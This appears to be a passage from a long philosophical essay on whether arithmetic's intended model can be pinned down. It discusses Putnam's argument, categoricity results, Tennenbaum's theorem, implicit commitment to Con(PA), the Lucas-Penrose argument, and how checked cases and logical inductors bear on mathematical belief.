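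A person who knew second-order logic only from its rules of proof could not single out the standard numbers any better than the inductor can. Hilary Putnam argued in "Models and Reality" (1980), in a passage that Button and Walsh quote, that using the formalism does not fix its intended interpretation. He wrote that anyone who thinks people have nevertheless grasped that interpretation must attribute "special powers" to the mind.

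Stewart Shapiro argues that mathematicians treat arithmetic as the study of one structure, that first-order logic can't account for this, and that the best explanation is that they understand something stronger. Others think arithmetic is like the theory of groups, which has many models and no intended one. They can accept Dedekind's proof and conclude that "every set" is as indeterminate as "number". The theorem shows that either both notions are determinate or neither is, so it doesn't settle this disagreement.

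### Stating a condition and satisfying it

Putnam's argument applies to more than second-order logic. In one of his examples, there are exactly as many cats as cherries. We can pair each cat with a cherry and reinterpret every word to match, so that "cat" refers to cherries, "is asleep" is true of a cherry if its cat is asleep, and so on. Every sentence keeps its truth value. One might object that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, since "cause" can also be reinterpreted so that the objection stays true.

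The same objection applies to a speaker who adds "by 'numbers' I mean only what one reaches from 0 in finitely many steps". When the new sentence and everything else the speaker accepts are put in first-order form, they have a model in which "finitely many" applies to some infinite collections.

Putnam told a parable in which God gives words different meanings for men and women, without affecting which sentences are true. Sher adds a sequel in which God grows old and can no longer tell men's voices from women's. When God hears "some cats are black", God learns only that some cats are black or some dogs are white. PA's theorems give an inductor similarly little information about which model is the intended one.

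Critics of Putnam reply that satisfying a condition is different from stating it. If causal links connect "cat" with cats, the cherry interpretation is wrong, even if no one can say so in words that can't be reinterpreted. Similarly, if something about people's use of "every set" makes it cover all sets, a Henkin reading is wrong. The reply is a good answer to Putnam's argument as a proof that reference is indeterminate, because Putnam never shows that the right links are missing. But the reply doesn't identify the links. Cats can cause people to say "cat", but numbers don't cause anything, and Button and Walsh find it much less obvious what could connect "27" with 27.

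The sceptic also has a problem because first-order model theory itself depends on the notion of finiteness, as Timothy Bays points out. Formulas and proofs can have any finite length but cannot be infinite. So anyone who uses nonstandard models to argue that people have no definite notion of "finite number" relies on that notion to describe the models.

If "finite" had no definite meaning, neither would "PA proves 0 = 1", because a nonstandard number could then count as the code of a proof. The guarantee that every theorem of PA eventually reaches an inductor would also become unclear, since "eventually" means on a day numbered by a standard natural number. So anyone who considers truth in N obscure because it depends on N can't treat provability in PA as perfectly clear. This argument shows how much people would have to give up along with the standard numbers, but it doesn't explain how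 people came to grasp those numbers.

### Logics with finiteness built in

Full second-order logic is far stronger than the task requires. Several smaller additions to first-order logic also make arithmetic categorical.

| Addition | Axiom that excludes extra elements |
|---|---|
| A quantifier for "there are finitely many" | Every number has only finitely many numbers below it |
| A quantifier for "there are as many Fs as Gs" | If as many numbers lie below x as below y, then x = y |
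| Infinitely long disjunctions | Every number is 0, or 0′, or 0″, or … |

The axiom about "as many" works because any extra element c violates it. One can match the elements below c + 1 with those below c by sending c to 0, each ordinary number n to n + 1, and every other element to itself. So there are as many elements below c as below c + 1, although c and c + 1 are different.

Button and Walsh object that each addition presupposes what it is meant to explain. "Finitely many" does so explicitly, and understanding the infinite disjunction requires knowing how "…" continues. "As many" seems to avoid numbers, but it refers to every possible matching. In a nonstandard model of PA, no formula defines the matching just described, so a reading of "as many" that counts only definable matchings would no longer rule out c.

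*Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_{ω_1,ω}* (Baldwin and Brîncuş, 2026) changes the rules of inference instead. It starts from the ω-rule, which derives "every x has F" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Feferman's progressions imitate this rule. PA with the ordinary ω-rule proves all of true arithmetic, but it isn't categorical, because some nonstandard models agree with N on every sentence. Baldwin and Brîncuş therefore allow F to contain names for elements other than 0, 1, 2 and so on.

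Suppose a nonstandard model satisfied this stronger rule, and let d name one of its extra elements. Then 0 ≠ d, 1 ≠ d, 2 ≠ d and so on are all true. The rule gives "every x is different from d", and applying this to d gives d ≠ d. This is a contradiction, so no nonstandard model satisfies the rule. The argument also works for a theory much weaker than PA, without the induction schema.

A companion paper, *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026), answers the charge of circularity. The rule requires a premise for each name in a countably infinite set, and Baldwin and Brîncuş define "countably infinite" without mentioning numbers. A set is finite if every one-to-one map from it to itself covers the whole set. An infinite set is countable if each of its subsets is either finite or the same size as the set. Because these definitions don't use order,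 addition or induction, Baldwin and Brîncuş think someone could understand the rule without already having the concept of the natural numbers.

But the definition of "finite" refers to every map. PA proves that no definable one-to-one map sends the elements below c onto only some of them. So if "every map" means every definable map, the elements below c form a finite set, even though they include 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers. Someone who doubts that "every set" has a definite meaning will have the same doubt about "every map".

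Baldwin and Brîncuş would deny that this doubt makes sense. They follow Rudolf Carnap, who held that a question about numbers has an answer only within a framework of language and rules, and has no cognitive content when asked from outside every framework. They count "finite" and "countable" as notions of informal set theory, which mathematicians use before formalizing anything. This answers a critic who accepts informal set theory but suspects that the new logic is circular. It is less effective against Putnam, whose argument is about how the words of informal set theory got their meaning.

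Matteo De Benedetto and Lorenzo Rossi also appeal to research on how children learn to count. They describe a learner who connects numerals with collections of the right size and then generalises by induction to the whole sequence. Someone who has done this can take the premises of the ω-rule to mean that each object in the sequence has F. People therefore have a practice of counting that came before any axioms, which an inductor lacks. However, the step from the numerals a child has used to "the whole sequence" is the one that needs explaining.

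Even a person who understands the ω-rule cannot apply it by checking its infinitely many premises one at a time. Baldwin and Brîncuş agree with Alonzo Church that people cannot systematically follow such a rule in practice. A logical inductor cannot receive the rule's consequences from a program either, because they make up true arithmetic.

### Agreement between speakers

Charles Parsons considers two people, Kurt and Michael, who have each learned arithmetic and wonder whether they are talking about the same structure. Each has his own words for "number", "zero" and "successor", and each accepts induction for any predicate he understands. Once they learn each other's words, Kurt can use induction on predicates that contain Michael's words, and vice versa.

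They can then repeat Dedekind's proof in their shared language. The predicate "is paired with exactly one of Kurt's numbers" is true of Michael's zero, and whenever it is true of one of Michael's numbers, it is true of that number's successor. By Michael's induction principle, it is therefore true of all his numbers. The same argument with the names exchanged completes the proof. The result is called an internal categoricity theorem because it is a theorem of second-order logic that does not involve models, truth or reference. The proof needs only the usual rules, and neither speaker has to explain what "every set" ranges over. Jouko Väänänen and Tong Wang have published a simple proof.

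For every sentence φ of arithmetic, Kurt and Michael can prove that φ is true of Kurt's numbers exactly when it is true of Michael's. So if Kurt accepts Con(PA) and Michael rejects it, one of them is wrong.

But Kurt and Michael could both be talking about nonstandard numbers. The theorem holds in every Henkin model, including those in which Kurt's numbers contain extra elements. In such a model, Michael's numbers also contain extra elements, and the pairing matches them with Kurt's.

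A logical inductor shows the same combination of agreement and indeterminacy. If its base theory is a second-order system with both Kurt's and Michael's vocabularies, then for every φ it assigns limit probability 1 to "φ is true of Kurt's numbers if and only if it is true of Michael's". The limit probability that the system is consistent is the same in either vocabulary, but it is strictly between 0 and 1.

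Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity cannot refute a sceptic about reference, and they don't think Parsons intended it to. Parsons answers that sceptic with what he calls "acquiescence in our mother tongue". On this view, "27" in a person's own language refers to 27, and no theory of models has to explain why. The internal categoricity theorem addresses a different worry, that each person might have a private arithmetic. Hartry Field sees a gap in this use of the theorem, because Kurt has to assume that Michael's induction principle covers predicates that Kurt introduces.

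In a 2018 book, Button and Walsh developed this approach into a view they call internalism. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) describes it as a perspective from which internal theorems might be more useful, because the internalist declines to discuss what mathematical words refer to. In *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, Picollo and Waxman accept that internalism arguably explains how people pick out unique structures, but argue that this doesn't meet the whole challenge, which also concerns how mathematical language gets determinate content.

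### Numbers that people can compute with

People add and multiply numbers as well as stating axioms about them. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that the ability to add and multiply separates N from every nonstandard model of PA. A countable model's arithmetical operations are computable if its elements can be labelled 0, 1, 2 and so on in such a way that programs can work out the labels of sums and products. Hermes and Kirst (2023), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, state the theorem as saying that the standard model is the only countable model of PA whose arithmetical operations are computable. The theorem therefore excludes every countable nonstandard model of PA, and *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) notes that there are uncountably many of these.

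The proof uses a task that no program can perform. The task is to answer "yes" or "no" about every program, given its number. The answer must be "yes" for every program that outputs 0 and "no" for every program that outputs 1, but it can be either for the rest. If a program D could do this, one could write a program that runs D on its own number, outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and outputs 0 if the answer is "no". D would be wrong about that program.

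Let M be a nonstandard model of PA with an extra element e, and let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the primes in order. PA proves that for every n there is a number c that is the product of the primes pᵢ, with i below n, for which program i outputs 0 within n steps. This holds for every element of M, including e, so M contains such a c for n = e.

- If program i outputs 0, it does so after an ordinary number of steps. This is fewer than e steps, so pᵢ divides c.
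- If program i outputs 1, PA proves that it does, so M contains no run in which it outputs 0. Therefore pᵢ does not divide c.

If a program could compute addition in M, it could find out whether any pᵢ divides c. To test 5, it would go through the elements q of M, add five copies of q, and then add 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. PA guarantees that exactly one of these combinations gives c, so the search ends, and 5 divides c if the last number added was 0. The program could do the same for every pᵢ and so perform D's task. Therefore no program computes addition in M. Maia (2026) notes in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* that multiplication isn't computable in a nonstandard model either.

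Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten used the theorem in "Computational Structuralism" (2005) to argue that numbers are things people can compute with. This proposal is less open than the others to the charge of "just more theory", because children learn to add by practising a procedure on numerals, and being able to carry out a procedure is different from accepting a sentence about it. If this ability determines what "+" means, the condition that addition is computable holds whether or not anyone states it.

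In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Button and Smith (2012) argue that if there is a problem about how people grasp the standard model, Tennenbaum's theorem doesn't help to solve it. A program computes a sum only if it stops after finitely many steps, so an appeal to computable addition needs a notion of computation that doesn't already depend on the standard numbers. Button and Walsh also demand such a notion.

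PA proves that the school method for adding two numbers always stops, so M contains a "run" of the method that adds c to itself. The length of this run is an extra element of M. Anyone who counted such runs as finite would say that M's addition is computable, so the theorem excludes M only for someone who already requires runs to be finite in the ordinary sense.

A defender can return to the difference between satisfying a condition and stating it, because people's calculations do end after a standard number of steps. But people have only ever added fairly small numbers, and all models of PA agree about those. To get from these calculations to N, the defender has to say what people would do with numbers of any finite size, given enough time and paper, and "any finite size" is again the notion in question. Imagining a physical machine that runs forever has a similar problem, because it assumes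 the machine's steps are ordered like the standard numbers.

Tennenbaum's theorem also depends on taking addition and multiplication as basic. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, constructs a theory that has a computable nonstandard model and is equivalent to PA, meaning that each theory can define the other's basic notions. He starts from a known way to treat numbers as finite sets. The binary form of 13 is 1101, with a 1 in positions 0, 2 and 3, so 13 stands for the set {0, 2, 3}. His theory replaces membership with a three-place relation S, chosen so that x belongs to y exactly when S(x, y, z) holds for every z. A program can compute S in the nonstandard model, but to recover membership, and from it addition, the program would have to check infinitely many z.

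A defender of the computational proposal can answer that people learn to add and don't learn to compute S. This is reasonable, but the argument then rests on which operations people actually perform, as well as on computability. Pakhomov also shows, however, that no theory equivalent to true arithmetic in this sense has a computable nonstandard model, whatever its basic notions.

An inductor cannot exclude nonstandard models by learning that addition is computable. PA already proves "some program computes the sum of any two numbers", so the inductor gives this sentence a limit probability of 1. The sentence is true in every model of PA, including the nonstandard ones, where "program" and "stops" have that model's own meaning. A designer could try to impose computability from outside by keeping only the models in which addition really is computable. Only copies of N would remain, but no computable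 sequence of prices converges to the resulting probabilities.

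## Whether people's beliefs about arithmetic go beyond proof

If people do mean N when they talk about numbers, most logicians would call both Con(PA) and the Gödel sentence G true. G is true exactly when PA does not prove it. PA proves neither sentence if it is consistent, and a logical inductor over PA can end up 99% confident of both or only 1% confident of both. Anyone who thinks 99% is the better answer needs grounds beyond PA's theorems.

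### Why people call Con(PA) true

*Gödelian sentences and semantic arguments* (Sandu, 2020) compares Michael Dummett's 1963 argument for the truth of G with two others. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of G. These sentences are true in every model of PA, so a model in which G is false must contain an extra element that "codes" a proof. N has no extra elements, so G is true in N. In Dummett's view, our intuitive grasp of N lets us pass from all the instances to the general statement.

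That step holds if people do mean N. The argument's earlier claim that no n codes a proof of G is weaker, because Dummett has to assume that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove G, and the code of that proof would be a counterexample.

Tarski's argument uses the notion of truth. Shapiro imagines a student who accepts a teacher's word that Con(PA) is true but wants to know why. The teacher can answer that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so PA does not prove 0 = 1. This is the argument used earlier for PA with a truth predicate. It explains Con(PA) to a student who already believes that PA's axioms are true of N. It won't persuade a student who doubts that PA is consistent, because that student also doubts that the axioms are true.

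Neil Tennant replaced the truth predicate with a further principle. For each property F that a finite calculation can check, he adds to PA the axiom "if PA proves F(n) for every n, then every n has F", and G follows. Sandu objects that only an understanding of the standard model justifies this principle. The principle also assumes as much as it supports, because it is equivalent to Con(PA) over PA. As with Artemov's list, PA can show that it proves every instance of Con(PA), so Tennant's principle gives Con(PA). Conversely, Con(PA) implies every case of the principle, because a consistent PA proves no false bounded sentence.

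Peter Koellner thinks the concept of number justifies induction for any meaningful predicate, including "is true", and not only for the formulas of PA. Someone who understands induction this way has the same reason to believe Con(PA) as to believe PA's induction axioms. Sandu disagrees because he thinks the new axioms describe methods of proof and add nothing to our understanding of numbers. Even if he is right about what they describe, the axioms could still be true and well supported.

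### Implicit commitment

John Myhill argued in 1960 that it is irrational to use methods of proof without admitting that they are correct. People who spell out their methods must then accept that these methods never lead to 0 = 1, and Gödel's coding turns this into a sentence of arithmetic that the methods cannot prove. Walter Dean uses the name "implicit commitment thesis" for the general claim that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not prove, usually including the theory's reflection schema.

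Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) defends a precise version of the thesis. People are mathematically certain of a sentence if they have no mathematical grounds for doubting it, even if they have philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist. Suppose someone is certain of PA's axioms but has mathematical grounds for doubting "if PA proves φ, then φ". Then there must be a mathematically plausible situation in which PA proves φ but φ is false. Since φ follows from the axioms, at least one axiom must also be false in that situation, so this person has mathematical grounds for doubting the axioms after all.

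The person also has to recognise that the description of the axioms describes what they accept. Someone certain of PA is therefore not committed to the consistency of T*, the theory described earlier, whose axioms are those of PA if Goldbach's conjecture is true and include 0 = 1 if it is false.

Brauer argues that nobody can be certain of an inconsistent theory in this sense, because the theory proves 0 = 1, and any ground for doubting 0 = 1 is a ground for doubting the axioms. So a claim to be certain of PA implies that PA is consistent, which makes such certainty hard to claim. Any doubts Gottlob Frege had about his axioms for arithmetic did not stop him from publishing them in 1893, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Brauer offers PA's basic axioms without induction as an example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt, but he doubts that his argument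 extends to beliefs with weaker justification.

*Soundness arguments and transmission* (Zicchetti 2023) connects this problem with a dispute about perception. Liberals hold that seeing a red wall justifies the belief that it is red, even if the viewer has no prior reason to think the lighting is normal. Conservatives require such a reason. On the liberal view, an argument from a theory's axioms to its soundness can give someone new justification. On the conservative view it can't, because the person needed a reason to trust the theory before relying on its axioms.

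A weaker proposal is that people are entitled to rely on PA's consistency by default, because doing arithmetic presupposes it. *On reflection* discusses the claim that one can come to know reflection principles without justifying them, and quotes Tyler Burge's view that no proof of arithmetic's consistency adds much to our grounds for believing it. Such an entitlement means that people don't have to defend the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

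### From instances to commitment

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a way to derive reflection from two principles about commitment. The first is roughly that two lists of axioms carry the same commitments if it is easy to show that they have the same theorems. The second is that anyone who accepts a list that recognisably includes F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on is also committed to "every n has F".

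For any sentence φ and number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". Adding all these sentences to PA's axioms doesn't change its theorems, so by the first principle it doesn't change anyone's commitments. By the second principle, people who accept the longer list of axioms are committed to the reflection instance for φ, "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ".

The derivation depends mostly on the second principle, which goes from instances to a general statement, a step that a logical inductor doesn't take. The derivation works equally well for PA + not Con(PA). Someone who accepted that theory would be committed to its consistency, which implies Con(PA) and so contradicts one of the theory's axioms. People can therefore use such a commitment to work out what else to believe if their axioms are true, but not to show that the axioms are true.

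Cezary Cieśliński uses a similar step in a theory of which sentences are believable. One of his axioms is that if F(n) is believable for every n, then so is "every n has F". Every theorem of PA counts as believable, and PA can show that it proves every instance of Con(PA), so Con(PA) is believable too. *Reflecting on believability* distinguishes two readings of "commitment" in this debate. On the stronger reading, which it attributes to Dean, people who accept PA are obliged to accept its reflection schema. On the weaker one, they have a good reason to accept it, but other considerations could outweigh that reason.

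### Dean's objection

Dean argues that some coherent reasons for accepting a theory support nothing beyond that theory. One example is William Tait's account of finitism, on which a finitist accepts only what Primitive Recursive Arithmetic (PRA) proves. PRA is a theory of step-by-step calculations with a limited form of induction. Adding uniform reflection even to a theory weaker than PRA yields the entire induction schema of PA, which Tait's finitist rejects. So a finitist committed to reflection would have to give up finitism.

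Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson, who thinks that PA proves exactly the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers. On his view, truths that PA doesn't prove involve hidden higher-order concepts. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to a schema of induction up to the infinite ordinal ε0, the length of induction that Gerhard Gentzen used to prove PA consistent in 1936. Isaacson could accept PA and still regard this schema as going beyond it.

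Brauer replies that his version of the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, because the finitist cannot recognise a description of the whole of PRA as something they accept. He concedes that Isaacson's position undermines the thesis in full generality, but not a slightly weaker version of it.

*The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* goes further towards Dean's view. It proposes that accepting a theory always brings a fixed set of commitments, called the semantic core, such as the claim that all the theory's axioms are true. Any other commitments depend on a person's reasons for accepting the theory. The core need not prove any new sentences about numbers. Deriving "all the theorems are true" from "all the axioms are true" requires induction for the truth predicate, which the core can leave out. People committed only to the core have no more reason than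 an inductor over PA to believe Con(PA).

Whether someone has reason to believe Con(PA) depends on why they accept PA. If they accept it because they think its axioms are true of N and its rules preserve truth, they have about as much reason to believe Con(PA) as to believe PA. If they accept it as a useful list of rules, or because it marks the limit of what they can perceive about numbers, they may have no such reason.

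### Lucas, Penrose and Putnam

Brauer points out that if his thesis is right, nobody can be mathematically certain that a particular formal system A proves exactly the sentences people can be certain of. Anyone certain of this would also be certain of Con(A), which A does not prove. But A's theorems might still be exactly the sentences people can be certain of, as long as nobody can be certain that they are.

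J. R. Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, concluded from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match what people are able to know. Suppose a machine lists exactly the sentences of arithmetic that a person can come to know. These sentences form a theory T, which does not prove its own Gödel sentence. But, they argued, the person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true. So the person can know a sentence that the machine doesn't list, which contradicts the assumption.

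Putnam replied to an argument of this kind in 1960. The person can prove only that if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and T can prove this too if it includes PA. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the person also has to know that T is consistent. A program that matched everything a mathematician could come to know would probably be far too complicated for the mathematician to tell whether it was consistent.

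Lucas answered that people are consistent, because an inconsistent machine would assert everything and people don't. But people can hold conflicting beliefs for years without noticing, and they can avoid drawing absurd conclusions even after they notice. Even if people know that their beliefs are consistent, they can infer that T is consistent only if they also know that T lists those beliefs.

In 1994 Penrose tried to supply this missing link by having the person reason from the assumption "I am T". The person argues that their own methods are sound, so under this assumption T is sound. Adding "I am T" to T then gives another sound theory, so its Gödel sentence is true. The person has concluded something that this theory cannot prove, although under the assumption it should capture all of their reasoning. Penrose concludes that the assumption is false. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that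 the contradiction comes from the premise that people know their own methods to be sound, much as a theory that contains its own reflection schema proves 0 = 1. Penrose's argument therefore gives no reason to reject "I am T" instead of that premise.

An inductor over PA assigns limit probability 1 to the conditional "if Con(PA), then G". To be more confident of G than the inductor is, a person needs separate evidence that PA is consistent.

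### Whether checked cases are evidence

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10^18. These checks don't affect the limit probability that an inductor gives the conjecture, but most people would say the checks make the conjecture more credible.

Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that the checks should not raise anyone's confidence. He accepted generalising from cases in science, but followed Frege in thinking that position in the number series matters in a way that position in space does not. Baker called a number "minute" if people can write it in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents but without exponents of exponents. Every number anyone can check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. Size affects a number's properties (squares and primes become rarer as numbers grow, for example), so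 any sample of checked numbers is biased. Baker concluded that such a sample gives no support to a claim about all numbers.

He attributed mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture to other evidence. For instance, larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways. The number 100 can be written as such a sum in 6 ways, and 1,000 in 28.

Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (*Journal for the Philosophy of Mathematics*), withdraws this conclusion. He still thinks the sample is biased, but now argues that the bias strengthens the evidence. Suppose we measure 1,000 professional athletes and all of them fall within a proposed limit on human strength. This supports the limit better than the same result from 1,000 people chosen at random would, because the athletes were more likely to exceed it.

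Baker thinks a false conjecture is likely to fail early, because the numbers up to 1,000 include a wide range of important properties, often in rare combinations. For example, 0, 1 and 144 are the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers. The number 2 is the only even prime and the exception that Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude.

Baker supports this view by pointing to how mathematicians work. They check the smallest numbers first and rarely sample larger ones at random, even when that would be easy. But small numbers are also easier to calculate with, as Baker acknowledges, so this habit is weak evidence for his view. His better point is that mathematicians decide which conjectures to try to prove partly by checking cases, which would make little sense if the checks were worthless.

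One of his own examples shows how badly checking can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. He had checked n up to 1,500, but the conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257. Baker correctly responds that evidence can support a claim that turns out to be false. But Pólya's conjecture failed because of a running count over hundreds of millions of numbers, which small cases test poorly, and not because some number combined unusual properties.

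Small cases are therefore better evidence for some conjectures than for others. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, contrasts Goldbach's conjecture, for which small numbers seem the most likely counterexamples, with the conjecture that no odd number is perfect. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is.) Any odd perfect number must be larger than 10^1500, so small cases don't test that conjecture.

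### Probabilities for general statements

Paseau also studies checked cases with probabilities. Let pn be a person's probability that n has F, given that all smaller numbers do. He takes the probability that every n has F to be the infinite product

p0 × p1 × p2 × ….

If this product is above 0, its factors must approach 1, and checking enough cases brings the probability of the general statement as close to 1 as we like. In one of his examples, that probability starts at about 0.71. Checking one case raises it to 0.89, a second to 0.96 and a third to 0.99.

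The infinite product gives the right value only if the person's probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition for F, which an inductor's limit does not satisfy for Con(PA). The result also depends on the person's initial probabilities. Someone who sets every pn at 0.999 gives the general statement probability 0, and no finite number of checks will change that. Checked cases can thus make people confident of a general statement if they already gave it a positive probability and treated the ordinary numbers as the only ones.

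Cases can also support a theory's consistency. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and several philosophers count this in its favour, though they disagree about how much. One worry is that every proof anyone has written is short. This troubles Paseau less than the small size of the numbers that have been checked, because it isn't clear that a proof's length affects whether it leads to a contradiction. He thinks the axioms a proof uses can matter more than its length. If one axiom is suspect, proofs that avoid it are little evidence that the whole theory is consistent.

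The arguments about Gödel sentences assumed that PA is consistent. Experience with PA, which has uncovered no contradiction, is evidence for Con(PA) that doesn't rely on that assumption. It is much weaker evidence that PA is sound, because if PA is consistent, centuries of experience with the unsound theory PA + not Con(PA) would never uncover a contradiction either.

Pruss (2018) observes that the checked cases support the truth of Goldbach's conjecture much more than its provability. People who believe the conjecture on this evidence are therefore not just predicting that somebody will find a proof. They are still committed to predicting that PA does not refute it, because the conjecture is a Π1 sentence, and if PA is consistent, such a sentence is true exactly when PA does not refute it. Belief in a Π2 sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, has no equivalent prediction about proofs.

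### Evidence from outside one formal system

Mennen gives a related reason not to trust a logical inductor too much on open conjectures. The inductor gets all its evidence from the proofs of one formal system, and he doubts that any single system's proofs account for all the evidence people have about mathematics. His examples of such evidence include physical experiments and human intuitions that we treat as a black box. He thinks an algorithm that handled every source correctly would be a huge advance in the philosophy of mathematics, and he doesn't expect one soon.

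An inductor can already use some of this evidence. Its traders can check examples, follow rules of thumb, and run a randomized test for prime numbers, as long as a program supplies pseudo-random choices. A trader that follows a reliable test will make money when the proofs arrive. A trader that follows a rule of thumb about independent sentences never gets this feedback, because shares in those sentences never pay out. People's intuitions about such sentences are in much the same position, since no proof from the axioms they accept will show whether the intuitions were right.

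A designer could also feed mathematicians' opinions into the modified inductor that learns from a sensor. The inductor would learn that most mathematicians believe Con(PA), but nothing in PA connects their opinions with facts about numbers. The designer could add an axiom linking the two, such as "if most mathematicians believe Con(PA), then Con(PA)". The inductor would then become certain of Con(PA), but it would be right only because the designer had chosen a true axiom. So people don't differ in kind from the inductor just because they have more sources of evidence. They would differ in kind only if they could tell which sources to trust in a way that no program could.

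### If human reasoning is computable

Imagine a mathematician who lives forever and uses every kind of evidence. Suppose a program could calculate this mathematician's confidence in each sentence on each day, that the confidence in each sentence approaches a limit, and that the limits are coherent over PA. The impossibility results then apply to the mathematician, because they hold for any such computable sequence of probabilities, whatever evidence goes into it. The limits cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition, and they cannot be 1 for every true Π1 sentence. So for some program that never halts, the mathematician's confidence that it never halts does not approach 1.

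The results don't identify that program in advance. The mathematician may well become certain of Con(PA), Con(ZFC) and Goldbach's conjecture, if they are true. An inductor over a stronger theory can become certain of them too, so being right about Con(PA) doesn't distinguish people from programs.

People also adopt new axioms over time. If a program can predict which ones, it can list all the axioms they ever accept. If that list is consistent and includes PA, some true Π1 sentences can't be proved from it. Changing one's mind makes a bigger difference, because someone who believes each Π1 sentence until a counterexample turns up will eventually be right about every one of them. No consistent theory with listable axioms can do this. But by the earlier results, this person's limiting beliefs can't be coherent over PA, and if they are even weakly coherent, they will be wrong about some true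 Π2 sentences.

Anyone who thinks people can be coherent in the limit and right about every Π1 sentence must therefore deny that human reasoning is computable. Penrose denies this and looks for a non-computable process in the physics of the brain. Mennen thinks physics appears to be computable. Even a non-computable process would have to produce the right answers, and people would face the difficulty, described earlier, of checking a device that is supposed to list exactly the true Π1 sentences.

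One could more easily deny that people are coherent, or that their opinions ever settle. Both denials are plausible for real people, but they hardly support the idea that people have special insight into numbers. One could also deny that people need a probability for every sentence. A reasoner with opinions only about Σ1 and Π1 sentences, and their combinations with "not", "and" and "or", can be computable, coherent and right about all of them in the limit, but it would have no opinion about the twin prime conjecture.

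Finally, one could reject the comparison with somebody who lives forever. Real people consider only finitely many sentences in their lifetimes, and for any finite list of truths about N there is a program that outputs them all. The impossibility results therefore don't place any particular truth beyond human reach. By the same reasoning, no finite record of correct beliefs could show that people do something a program can't.
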